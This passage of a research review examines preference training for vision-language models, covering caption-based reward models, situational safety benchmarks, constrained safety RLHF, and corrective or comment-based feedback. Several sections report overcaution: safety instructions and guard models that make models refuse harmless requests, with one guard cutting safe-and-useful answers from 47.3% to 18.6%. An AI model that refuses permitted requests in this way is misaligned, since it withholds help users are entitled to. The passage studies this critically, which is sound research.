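Transfer in the other direction, from images to text, would also suggest that the two kinds of preference have much in common. *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* (Li, Lin and Pei, 2024) studies LLaVA-1.5-13B, a version of the text model Vicuna further trained on images. The visual training had weakened its text abilities. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended text questions, Vicuna scored 6.57 and LLaVA 5.99.

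LLaVA wrote four answers to each of about 5,000 questions about images, half of them about scientific graphs. Gemini rated the answers on criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. Each preference pair combined the best answer with one that scored at least two points lower. DPO on these pairs raised LLaVA's MT-Bench score to 6.73, above Vicuna's, even though every training question was about an image. Training LLaVA to imitate Gemini's own answers to the same questions lowered the score to 5.01.

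The model also improved on open-ended questions about images, from 36.3 to 41.2 on MM-Vet and from 73.1 to 79.1 on LLaVA-Bench. It fell from 67.4% to 66.8% on MMBench, a multiple-choice test where scores depend less on how an answer reads. These results fit a gain in $g$, the part of answer quality that doesn't depend on the image.

To check their labels, Li and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. The MT-Bench score was 6.35 with a quarter of the pairs swapped and 6.26 with half swapped. They take the decline as evidence that the labels are good. But when half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about which answer is better, and the model still kept over a third of its gain. Part of the gain therefore came from something other than the preferences, or from chance, since they tested each model only once. They also didn't compare their results with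 training on 5,000 text preferences, which might have repaired the text abilities just as well.

Image preferences have not helped text reward models in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues added their image collections to the four text collections, the resulting reward model did no better on text benchmarks than one trained on the text alone. They recommend a separate reward model for text.

### What captions leave out

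MSRL and RoVRM both use captions to connect text preferences to image preferences, and captions work well on some benchmarks. When MSRL replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's descriptions, its caption-trained model scored up to 75.5%, almost the same as the finished model's 75.9% with the real images.

The pictures may still have been necessary, because GPT-5 had processed them and may have detected details that an 8-billion-parameter model would miss. The weaker captioner in the merging experiment, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, raised the text reward model's hallucination score only from 31.4% to 37.8%, even though it received the question before describing the image.

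A caption has to mention the detail that decides between two answers, and the writer may not know which detail that will be. "A shop with a glass door and a sign" describes the photo correctly but leaves out the time on the clock and the words on the sign. A judge can be accurate even when many captions omit the deciding detail. If captions contained it in 70 of 100 pairs, a judge that used it perfectly and guessed on the rest would still be right 85% of the time. Layout, small differences in colour and the exact position of a clock's hands are also hard to put into words. In the geometry experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning with captions produced a smaller gain than training with the diagrams.

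### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

None of these studies isolates the effect of replacing image preferences with the same number of text preferences. MSRL used 400,000 text preferences and about 20,000 with images or videos, and no baseline received 400,000 image preferences. Its gain shows that adding plentiful text preferences to scarce image data helps, but not which kind improves the model more per example. RoVRM has the same limitation because the full method used text and captions that its image-only baseline did not.

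*BaseReward* makes the most closely matched comparison, training one model on the 83,000 image preference pairs of RLAIF-V and another on the 65,000 text pairs of Tulu-3. The model trained on image pairs scored 32 points higher on hallucination, while the model trained on text pairs scored 13 points higher on safety and bias and 3 to 4 points higher on knowledge and short questions about images. But the datasets differ in their questions, answers and sources of preferences, as well as in whether they include images. A fairer test would train one model on photos and another on paragraphs containing the same facts, with the same questions, answers and number of pairs.

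Li and colleagues' *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* compares RLAIF-V's preference pairs with an equal number of pairs from a third kind of data, captions matched with altered copies, which requires images but no preferences. With 15,000 pairs of each kind and only a scoring layer trained on a frozen vision-language model, the caption pairs beat the preference pairs by 3 to 4 points on Multimodal RewardBench and by 2 to 5 on VL-RewardBench, including its hallucination questions. Training the whole model raised the score from the preference pairs by 11 points. Even when datasets are the same size, their value depends on how much of the model is trained.

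How the captions differ also matters. When the wrong caption came from another photo instead of an edit, the reward model ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse on the benchmark than the original model without this training. For example, it could reject a caption about horses for a photo of a shop without reading the clock in the photo.

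## Does the feedback help when the meaning lies in text and image together?

A request and a picture can each be harmless but dangerous in combination, which is a harder case than hallucination. If a user asks "How can I practise running here?" and the photo shows a clear path, the model should give ordinary training tips. If the photo shows the edge of a cliff, it should start with a warning. A model can name everything in the cliff photo correctly and still give the wrong answer. The evidence so far suggests that preference training makes models more cautious in general but hardly better at telling two such scenes apart.

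### One question, two places

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MSSBench, a benchmark built from cases where the meaning depends on both text and image. The model has to judge how safe a request is in the pictured situation, and the request alone should not be enough to decide.

For everyday conversation, the researchers started with ordinary photos. GPT-4o named an activity that was safe in each one, then described a place where the same activity would do harm. Swinging a baseball bat, for example, is fine on a playing field but not inside a shop. The researchers found a web photo of the second place, and three of them checked the examples. GPT-4o wrote a question to go with both photos. This gave 1,200 combinations of question and photo. In another 760, the model controls a household robot, which might be told to turn on a microwave with a knife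 inside. Half of the scenes in each part are safe.

Suppose a model ignores the picture and warns the user with probability $p$. It handles the unsafe scenes correctly with probability $p$ and the safe ones with probability $1-p$, so its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score 50% on MSSBench. The benchmark therefore tests context understanding more directly than a hallucination score, which a model can improve by mentioning fewer objects.

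The table shows the accuracy of four of the eight models tested in 2024, in per cent.

| Model | Conversation, safe | Conversation, unsafe | Robot, safe | Robot, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 99.1 | 1.7 | 99.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 19.8 | 99.7 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5 | 34.3 | 98.8 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8 | 43.5 | 98.4 | 13.4 |

Claude had the best overall score, 64.0%. Nearly all the errors were ordinary, helpful answers in dangerous places. When asked to judge safety explicitly, the models recognised more of the dangers but also raised more false alarms. Some open models mentioned a hazard when captioning the photo, then ignored it when judging the request.

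In a follow-up on the robot tasks, one copy of the model identified the fact that safety depended on, such as what was in the microwave, and a second copy checked it and responded. GPT-4o scored 69.0% this way, 82.2% when the researchers told it which fact to check, and 87.1% when they also gave it the correct observation. Claude scored 62.1%, 76.3% and 83.6% in the same three conditions. Both models had more difficulty identifying the relevant fact than observing it correctly.

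Newer small models still have this problem. In the PrefMind experiments by Zou and colleagues, Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 61.0%, 53.3% and 54.9% before any further training. The largest current models may do much better.

The main results in *Multimodal Situational Safety* include no human score. People would probably do well, since the researchers kept only examples whose labels they accepted, but checking labels doesn't measure how well people answer the questions.

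### Changing the question as well

A model could get the cliff example in MSSBench right without reading the question, by warning whenever a photo looks dangerous. Scenes like the shop limit this shortcut because they look harmless, but the two photos in a pair still differ in many ways besides the one that matters.

Later benchmarks control the differences more tightly. *SafetyPairs* (2025) contains over 1,500 pairs and uses image-editing models to change only the safety-relevant feature of a picture. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) varies either the image or the wording. In one example, the photo shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the user asks about standing "behind" or "beyond" it. *MCBench* (2026) adds sound, so the model must combine an image, an audio clip and an utterance.

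He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, vary both the image and the request. Their benchmark, JudiBench, includes groups of four cases that cross two images with two requests. One group uses two crops of a photo of a lifting sling, only one of which shows that the sling is frayed. The user wants either to lift something with it or to use it in a lesson with no load. Let $f_{ij}$ be 1 if image $i$ and request $j$ are risky in combination, and 0 otherwise. The researchers summarise each group as

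$$\Delta = (f_{00} - f_{01}) - (f_{10} - f_{11})$$

Only the frayed crop with the lifting request has $f = 1$, so $\Delta = (1-0)-(0-0) = 1$. If a model added a danger score for the image to one for the request, $\Delta$ would always be 0, because the image's score cancels within each bracket and the difference between the requests cancels between the brackets. So a model can get these groups right only if the image changes how much the request matters. The shop door works the same way, since the time on the clock matters for "now" but not for half past three.

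JudiBench has 60 groups in which $\Delta$ is not zero. Neither Qwen3-VL-4B nor Qwen3-VL-8B labelled all four cases correctly in any of them. JudiAct, which the team trained from Qwen3-VL-4B as a guard model to check requests or answers for another model, did so in 19. It learned from 20,126 labelled cases, not from preference pairs, so its gain shows that models can partly learn this skill, but not that they can learn it from preference votes.

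People don't find these decisions easy either. For each case, two annotators independently chose whether the assistant should allow the request, warn the user, ask for verification or refuse, and they agreed 85.5% of the time. This figure measures the annotators' consistency, not human accuracy.

### SPA-VL, with one label for two aims

The preference datasets built for safety are less closely matched. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) produced 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. They searched a web collection for images related to 53 kinds of harm. Gemini wrote an easy question about each image, then a harder question and a provocative statement. Twelve models supplied answers, and GPT-4V picked the better of two, considering harmlessness and helpfulness together. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. In samples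 of 530 pairs for each type of question, people agreed with its choices 94% to 98% of the time.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on about 30,000 examples lowered the share of unsafe answers from 20.5% to 0.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 44.2% to zero on SPA-VL's own safety test. The helpfulness score on a set of ordinary text requests also rose, from 51.0% with 100 training examples to 69.5% with 30,000.

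The breakdown of MM-SafetyBench results suggests that much of this gain has little to do with combining text and image. The share of unsafe answers fell most, from 34.5% to zero, on questions with no picture. On questions with generated pictures, it started at only 7.7%. The model had learned to decline harmful requests, which text preferences could plausibly teach too.

*Safe RLHF-V* makes a related criticism. It compares how often models give unsafe answers to a dataset's questions with and without the images. For Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the images raised the rate from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL, and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V, the dataset built for *Safe RLHF-V*. The images therefore matter more in BeaverTails-V, but the rise in unsafe answers doesn't prove that they change what the requests mean, because a model's safety training may work less well when a picture is present.

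### Separate labels and a limit on harm

BeaverTails-V labels helpfulness and safety separately, so the same answer can win on one and lose on the other. With a single vote, annotators would have to decide whether a useful but risky answer beats a safe but useless one, and they may decide differently. Safety scores run from −3 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, while an answer that explains the danger and gives advice gets 2 or 3.

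The researchers train a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness preferences and a cost model $C$ on the safety preferences. A positive cost means that an answer is unsafe. The aim is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(I,x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(I,x,y) \leq 0$$

This needs a cost model with a meaningful zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone can't provide because it depends only on gaps between scores. The cost model therefore has a second term in its loss. If $y_1$ is the less safe answer and $y_2$ the safer one, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the loss is

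$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_1) - C(y_2))\big] - k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_1 C(y_1)) + \log\sigma(s_2 C(y_2))\big]$$

where $I$ and $x$ are left out for brevity. The first term puts the answers in order, and the second pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

To enforce the limit, the training introduces a multiplier $\lambda$. With $J_R$ and $J_C$ as the model's average reward and cost, the problem becomes

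$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the model learns to produce answers with a high $R - \lambda C$. The table shows this value for the running question, using invented scores.

| Scene | Answer | $R$ | $C$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge | running tips | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
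| Cliff edge | warning | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Clear path | running tips | 2.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Clear path | warning | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the tips win in both scenes, and at $\lambda = 3$ the warning does. Only values between about 0.3 and 1.9 give the right answer in both. The multiplier sets how cautious the model is, but the reward and cost models have to distinguish the scenes. If they ignored the photo, each response would get the same scores in both scenes, and no value of $\lambda$ would give the right answer in both.

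Training adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{proj}_{[0,\,\nu]}\big[\lambda + \alpha(J_C - b)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $b$ is the permitted average cost, and the projection keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and an upper bound $\nu$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, an average cost of 0.8 raises $\lambda$ by 0.08, while an average cost of −0.3 lowers it by 0.03. Because the update uses an average, very safe answers to some requests can offset unsafe answers to others.

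The method comes from text models, where *BeaverTails* (2023) describes the same kind of adaptive weight. *Safe RLHF-V* adds the upper bound because training with images could collapse without it. In the reported run, $\lambda$ quickly reached the bound, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, and then fell to zero. With a fixed $\lambda$, the results depended heavily on its value, and some models produced gibberish.

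Safety was also harder to learn from preferences than helpfulness. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%. The cost model reached 79.3% with 15,000 pairs.

### How much safety and how much help?

*Safe RLHF-V* reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model, so these gains appear to be relative to a 50% win rate. A 34% gain would then mean a win rate of about 67%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the win rate averaged 68% on safety and 75% on helpfulness over five test sets.

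Training on only one kind of preference shifted the balance between safety and helpfulness much further. On the BeaverTails-V test, the same model won 23.5% of safety comparisons after DPO on helpfulness preferences and 95.7% after reinforcement learning on safety preferences. *Safe RLHF-V* won 57.9% on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness. Its constraint prevented the usual loss of safety, but the method missed most of the safety gain from training on safety preferences alone.

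MOSSBench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, which a win rate for helpfulness doesn't show. Its requests are safe but include something that looks sensitive. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a general safety instruction made Qwen3-VL refuse 40.3% of them. Supervised fine-tuning for safety modestly raised refusals of harmless requests and also raised refusals of their harmful counterparts, which may mean only that the model refuses more readily.

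The trade-off is starker with guard models. He et al. tested eight guards with Qwen3-VL-4B, running them either before or after it answered. When GuardReasoner-Omni-7B checked requests beforehand, the share of safe outcomes on the risk benchmark VLSBench rose from 58.6% to almost 100%. But on SIUO, which tests risks that arise from image and text combined, the share of answers both safe and useful fell from 47.3% to 18.6%. Only one of the 16 arrangements improved on the unguarded model's SIUO result, by 0.6 percentage points.

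JudiAct did better on MSSBench, but it probably also raised false alarms. When it checked finished answers, accuracy on the unsafe robot tasks was 84.0%, compared with 5.5% when the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B checked them. These tasks make up nearly a fifth of the benchmark, so the improvement should have added about 15 points to the overall score, but the score rose by only 4.3 points, from 57.3% to 61.6%. JudiAct must have lost about 11 points elsewhere, most likely by intervening in safe scenes.

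### Preference training on the paired test

Zou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on preferences. They took their 9,369 safety pairs from BeaverTails-V. MM-SafetyBench scores rose in all 21 combinations of the seven methods and three model sizes, by a median of 7.0 points. MSSBench scores rose in only nine, with a median change of −0.2 points.

The contrast was sharpest at 2 billion parameters, where the Generative RLHF-V method raised the MM-SafetyBench score from 53.6% to 75.0% but lowered the MSSBench score from 61.0% to 54.2%. The MM-RLHF experiment fits the same pattern, since its safety gain came with more refusals and slightly worse recognition of dangers.

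This is good evidence that ordinary safety preferences don't teach models to distinguish the scenes, but it doesn't show that no preference data could. Three-quarters of Zou and colleagues' pairs concerned helpfulness. The safety pairs also come from a dataset that gives each image eight different prompts, whereas MSSBench gives the same text different images.

The main experiments in *SPA-VL* and *Safe RLHF-V* also don't isolate how much the images contribute to these gains, because neither repeats the training on the same pairs with the images removed or swapped. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) compares several preference datasets using the same starting model and settings, and measures refusals of harmless requests as well as safety. This ranks the datasets more fairly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the images either, because the datasets also differ in their questions and answers.

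The closest evidence comes from one part of JudiAct's training. An extra loss trains the model to match labels correctly to a group of related cases, compared with every other way of distributing the same labels. Because every arrangement uses the same labels, a general tendency to answer "dangerous" cancels out, as the text-only shortcut does when the preferred answer changes with the photo. Adding this loss raised the F1 score on combined image-and-request risk from 49.2% to 50.5%. But it lowered the share of SIUO answers that were both safe and useful from 43.1% to 40.7% when the guard checked requests beforehand. All the versions were trained with images, so even this comparison tests a way of using related cases and doesn't isolate what the images contributed.

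## Is a comment, a marked region or a gaze record worth more than a vote?

Suppose an annotator votes for "No, you'll have to wait" over "Yes, the sign says open until 5". The vote records which answer is better, but not that the model misread a number or that the sign in the window is the evidence. A training method has to infer both from many such votes. If both answers misread the sign, choosing between them can't provide the right time.

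Annotators can add the missing information by correcting the wrong words, writing a comment or marking part of a picture. Models trained on corrections and comments have often done better than models trained on votes. But most of these experiments also changed which answers the model learned from, so they are weaker evidence that the form of the feedback caused the improvement.

### Correcting the wrong words

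DPO uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is a sum over its words:

$$\log \pi(y \mid I,x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid I, x, y_{<i})$$

When two answers differ in wording throughout, the loss favours every word of the chosen one, including words that had nothing to do with the vote. *RLHF-V* avoids this by having people edit the model's own answer. They might change "The sign says back at 5, so you'll have to wait" to "The sign says back at 3, so you'll have to wait". The first five words are the same in both versions and follow the same text, so their probabilities cancel in the DPO loss, and most of the training signal falls on the number.

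The words after the correction follow different text, so they don't cancel exactly. *RLHF-V* therefore gives corrected words more weight. With $u$ for the unchanged words and $c$ for the corrected ones, it replaces the sum above with

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in u} \log p(y_i \mid I,x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p(y_i \mid I,x,y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|$$

where $\gamma = 5$. The answer about the sign has eleven words, one of them corrected, so $N = 10 + 5 = 15$. The number carries a third of the weight instead of an eleventh.

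The researchers collected about 1,400 corrected answers from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

To test the result, people labelled the hallucinations in answers to 146 prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of hallucination.

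| Version | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Trained on ordinary questions about images (VQAv2) | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| The same, then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| The same, then weighted DPO on the corrections | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination in the paper's abstract is the relative drop for objects. For hallucinations of any kind, the relative drop is 26%, and half of it came from VQAv2, a dataset of short questions and answers with no preferences. The corrections account for most of the rest. The extra weight on corrected words made a difference of two points, or about three answers, and increased errors about numbers. This fits the cancellation above, since a corrected pair already directs most of the signal to the corrected words without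 weights.

On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. The LLaVA-Bench score for detailed description also fell, from 79.7 to 75.3, so some of the first drop may come from plainer descriptions.

To compare corrections with votes, the researchers trained Muffin on 2,200 of the votes about hallucination that Sun and colleagues had collected. About 200 corrections reduced hallucination as much as these votes. But the corrections fixed Muffin's own mistakes, while the votes compared answers from a version of LLaVA. When the researchers used the same corrections to train LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. Part of the corrections' advantage may therefore come from training a model on its own errors, which would also have been possible with votes between Muffin's answers.

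*RLHF-V* also argues that corrections rule out superficial patterns in the wording, because the two answers in a pair differ only where one was wrong. But when Li and colleagues later trained a reward model on these pairs without the images, it still ranked 85.5% of held-out pairs correctly. People's corrections evidently follow patterns of their own, such as making the answer longer.

One of the paper's tests examined how context affects hallucination. Vision-language models often mention things that are typical of a scene but absent from the photo, such as a person in an empty street. The researchers measured how much more often models falsely mentioned common objects in photos of four typical scenes than in photos generally. The average increase was 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and only 1.7 for the model trained on corrections, which the researchers take as evidence of robustness.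 The trained model hallucinated much less both in these scenes and in general, but its rate rose by about the same proportion. It went from 3.9% to 5.6%, while LLaVA-1.5's went from 21.8% to 31.0%, both increases of just over 40%.

### Written comments on text, images, audio and video

A person can correct a sentence but can't easily redraw a picture or re-record a sound, though they can still describe what is wrong with either. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Align Anything*, used this idea to collect 200,000 items of preference data across text, images, audio and video.

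The data cover eight tasks, from questions about images to generating sound from a description. The prompts draw on 24 existing datasets, and 27 models generated the answers. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several criteria and gave reasons. Three criteria apply to every task: following the prompt, obeying logical and physical rules, and giving enough information. Others depend on the material, such as whether motion in a video is natural, or whether the text and picture fit together when a model produces both.

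The annotators also wrote language feedback, which consists of a critique and a suggested improvement. For the shop door, the critique might be "The answer gives 5 as the reopening time, but the sign shows 3", and the suggestion "Correct the time and say how long the wait is". GPT-4o helped annotate text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped with video and audio, so the comments are not purely human.

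Ji and colleagues wanted comments because people's votes became less consistent when the material included more than text. They had ten annotators compare 100 pairs from each task and measured their agreement, shown here as a percentage.

| Task | Votes alone | With language feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Questions about images | 62.5 | 70.5 |
| Questions about videos | 62.1 | 67.2 |
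| Questions about audio | 61.8 | 68.6 |
| Generated images | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Generated text with images | 62.7 | 68.3 |
| Generated videos | 60.8 | 65.8 |
| Generated audio | 58.7 | 64.3 |

Comments barely changed agreement on text, but they narrowed the gap in agreement between text and questions about images from 10.7 points to 3.6.

These percentages look closer together than they are, because two people who toss coins agree half the time. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability

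$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 62.5% corresponds to $q = 0.75$, so a single vote on an image question would be wrong a quarter of the time. Agreement of 70.5% corresponds to $q = 0.82$, and the 73.2% for text to $q = 0.84$. These values are only a rough guide, because the formula applies only to agreement among people. Ji and colleagues present the figures both as that and as a check on how well labels made jointly by people and AI models match human preferences.

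Higher agreement also doesn't guarantee more accurate labels. Writing a comment may make annotators check the sign and the clock before they choose. But if several annotators read the same critique, they may agree because it persuaded all of them. A critique that gave the wrong time, 3:10, would then lead them all to vote for "Yes, go ahead".

### From comments to new preference pairs

Ji and colleagues don't train the answering model on the comments directly. They first train a copy of it to imitate them, which gives a feedback model $M_\phi$. The original model $\pi_\theta$ then writes an answer $y$, the feedback model comments on it, and the original model writes a revision $y^*$ with the comment in its prompt:

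$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,x), \qquad c \sim M_\phi(\cdot \mid I,x,y), \qquad y^* \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,x,c)$$

The revision and the original form a new preference pair, with the revision preferred. The team can use such pairs for DPO or to train a reward model for PPO.

In the shop door example, the model might first answer "No, you'll have to wait". The feedback model comments that the answer should say until when, and the model revises it to "No, it reopens at 3". From this pair, the model learns to include the time without being asked. But the feedback model starts as a copy of the answering model, so if neither can read the sign, the feedback model may ask for a detail that the answering model then invents.

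The feedback model needed training on the annotated comments to be useful. With that training, GPT-4o preferred the revision to the original in 57.8% of cases on questions about images. When the untrained model commented on its own answers, the figure was 44.8%, so its advice tended to make answers worse. Even with the trained model, up to 42% of revisions were no better than the original in GPT-4o's judgment, depending on how the researchers counted ties. A pair built from one of those revisions would carry the wrong label.

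The pairs still worked well for training. The table shows results for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on LLaVA-Bench and on MIA-Bench, which tests whether a model follows several instructions about an image at once. Ordinary DPO and PPO used the annotators' choices between existing answers, while training labeled "with comments" used pairs that came from revisions.

| Test and model | Before | DPO | DPO with comments | PPO | PPO with comments |
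|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, 7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
| LLaVA-Bench, 13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| MIA-Bench, 7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| MIA-Bench, 13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |

Comments improved every result, adding an average of 4.2 points to DPO and 4.1 to PPO. However, both tests reward complete, well-organised answers, and neither measures hallucination directly.

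### The claim of a 5.83-fold improvement

Ji and colleagues report an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF, but the gains they publish don't reproduce that number. Their nine comparisons cover five kinds of task. Ordinary DPO improved the model in eight of them, and dividing the gain with comments by the gain without in each of those eight gives an average ratio of 5.0. For PPO, the same calculation is possible in seven comparisons, and the average ratio is 2.1.

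Most of the DPO average comes from two results where ordinary DPO gained very little. On Video-ChatGPT, a test of questions about videos that scores answers from 1 to 5, ordinary DPO gained 0.02 and DPO with comments gained 0.28, a ratio of 14. On MIA-Bench, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 0.38 with ordinary DPO and 5.09 with comments, a ratio of 13.4. The other six ratios average 2.1. If ordinary DPO had gained 0.04 on Video-ChatGPT instead of 0.02, a difference no user would notice, the ratio would have halved.

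The median of the eight DPO ratios, 2.8, is a fairer summary, but ratios also obscure cases where votes did harm. LLaVA-7B's change from −1.83 to +7.33 on LLaVA-Bench is among the largest benefits in the table, but it has no meaningful ratio.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. Ordinary training used answers from many models, while the revised pairs contain only the trained model's own answers. This difference may not be enough to explain the gain, since training on a model's own answers helped much less than training on human-ranked answers in the MM-RLHF experiment. A cleaner test would have people vote on the same originals and revisions, then train on those votes.

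Each comment also seems to be more useful than each vote. Ji and colleagues trained feedback models on 25%, 50% or 75% as many comments as there were votes, then used them to generate the same number of pairs. The results still beat DPO on the votes. However, this comparison doesn't account for time, and a comment takes longer to give than a vote. The finding is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' work on critiques in MM-RLHF, where a reward model judged answers far better once a person had pointed out the error.

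*Align Anything* includes a test of how well models combine different kinds of material. Each of the 164 questions comes with a picture or video and a sound, and the answer depends on all of them. For example, the picture shows a frightened person, and the sound of a barking dog explains why. This comes close to measuring context understanding, but the published results cover only existing models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 6.1 out of 10. They don't cover the models trained with language feedback, so the gains above don't show whether comments help a model combine visual and audio information.

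### Marking where a picture went wrong

When the output is an image, an annotator can point to the fault. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected this kind of feedback on 18,000 generated images. Three annotators per image clicked on places that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, or that didn't match the prompt. Each click marked a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image height. The annotators also marked the words in the prompt that the image got wrong and scored the image from 1 to 5 on plausibility, fit with the text, aesthetics and overall quality.

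Suppose a model is given the prompt "a shop door with a sign reading 'back at 3' and a clock showing 2:40" and draws a clock with three hands. An annotator could click on the clock and mark "2:40" in the prompt. This links part of the image to part of the text, which a vote does not do.

Liang and colleagues averaged the clicks into heatmaps and trained a model to predict the heatmaps, words and scores for new pictures. The model located implausible areas fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and human heatmaps on images that had such areas. For areas that didn't match the prompt, the correlation was only 0.21. The model flagged 34% of the words that people had marked as wrong in the picture, and people had marked 61% of the words it flagged.

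So the model was weakest at the part of the task that needs both text and image. Annotators can see a distorted hand without reading the prompt, but if the prompt asks for a clock and the image has none, there is no location to mark, and they have to decide whether and where to click. Liang and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity made the labels noisy.

They then used the predictions to improve Muse, an image generator that hadn't produced any of the annotated pictures. They had Muse make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, then trained it further on each prompt's top-scoring image if the score passed a threshold. On 100 new prompts, six people found the new version's image more plausible than the original's in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. This training used only the predicted plausibility score, though, so a plain rating might have been enough.

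The researchers used the heatmaps differently, to repair individual pictures. After the model predicted which areas looked wrong, Muse redrew only those areas several times, and the researchers kept the version with the highest plausibility score. Their examples include a baseball with the Parthenon on its cover. A marked region is clearly useful for this kind of repair, since a vote doesn't identify which area to redraw. This work doesn't establish whether regions also make better training data than votes, because the researchers didn't compare a model trained on the marks with one trained on votes on the same images.

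### When more detail makes a reward model worse

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, compared detailed feedback with a simple score more directly. They used about 5,000 generated images, each rated by nine people on a scale of 1 to 4. One reward model learned to predict the average rating. The others first predicted up to twelve attributes, $s^1, \dots, s^{12}$, and then combined them:

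$$R(x) = \sum_m w_m\, s^m(x) + b$$

Eight attributes described the image, such as whether it was photorealistic, bright, chaotic or funny. The other four described how well its objects, actions, properties and relations matched the prompt.

The reward model trained on simple ratings predicted people's ratings of new images better than the one trained on detailed feedback, and it needed fewer labels. The difference mattered less when Collins and colleagues used the models to choose among newly generated images. People preferred the simple model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the detailed model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest.

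A second experiment helps explain the poor result. The researchers replaced human ratings with a fixed rule that called an image good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. When the detailed model learned those three attributes, it beat the model trained only on the good-or-bad verdict. Adding the other attributes helped little. When the detailed model learned only attributes the rule ignored, its accuracy dropped sharply.

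The formula shows why, since the reward model's score depends on the image only through the listed attributes. If users care whether the clock shows 2:40 but the list contains only attributes like "bright" and "captivating", no choice of weights can make the score reflect the time. A model that learns from the overall rating can use anything in the image that people respond to.

A weighted sum also can't make one attribute matter more in some situations than in others. Collins and colleagues give the example of a user who wants photorealistic owls in a presentation but not on a T-shirt. The original annotators had rated each image for a particular use, but the experiment averaged those ratings, which removed the context before training began.

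The result doesn't show how well detailed human feedback would work, because AI models supplied all the attribute labels. If those labels differed from what people would have said, the models trained on them learned from worse data. People also found many of the attributes hard to judge. When asked which of two images was funnier, they were unsure 98.6% of the time. Judging all eight image attributes took them about three minutes, compared with 53 seconds for an overall preference.

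Critiques can fail in a similar way when they add no information. In an experiment in *RPO* (2025), GPT-4o wrote instructions for editing generated images. Reward models rated the edited images higher when GPT-4o worked directly from the image and the prompt than when it wrote a critique first and worked from that. GPT-4o wrote both the critique and the instructions, so any mistake in the first carried over into the second. A person's comment could have contained something GPT-4o missed.

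### Eye movements predicted from text

Comments and marks take effort, so some researchers look for signals that people give without trying. Eye movements are one candidate, because readers tend to linger on words that are difficult or surprising. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added gaze information to reward models for text. Their experiments involve no images, so they are relevant to multimodal feedback only because gaze is itself a non-text signal.

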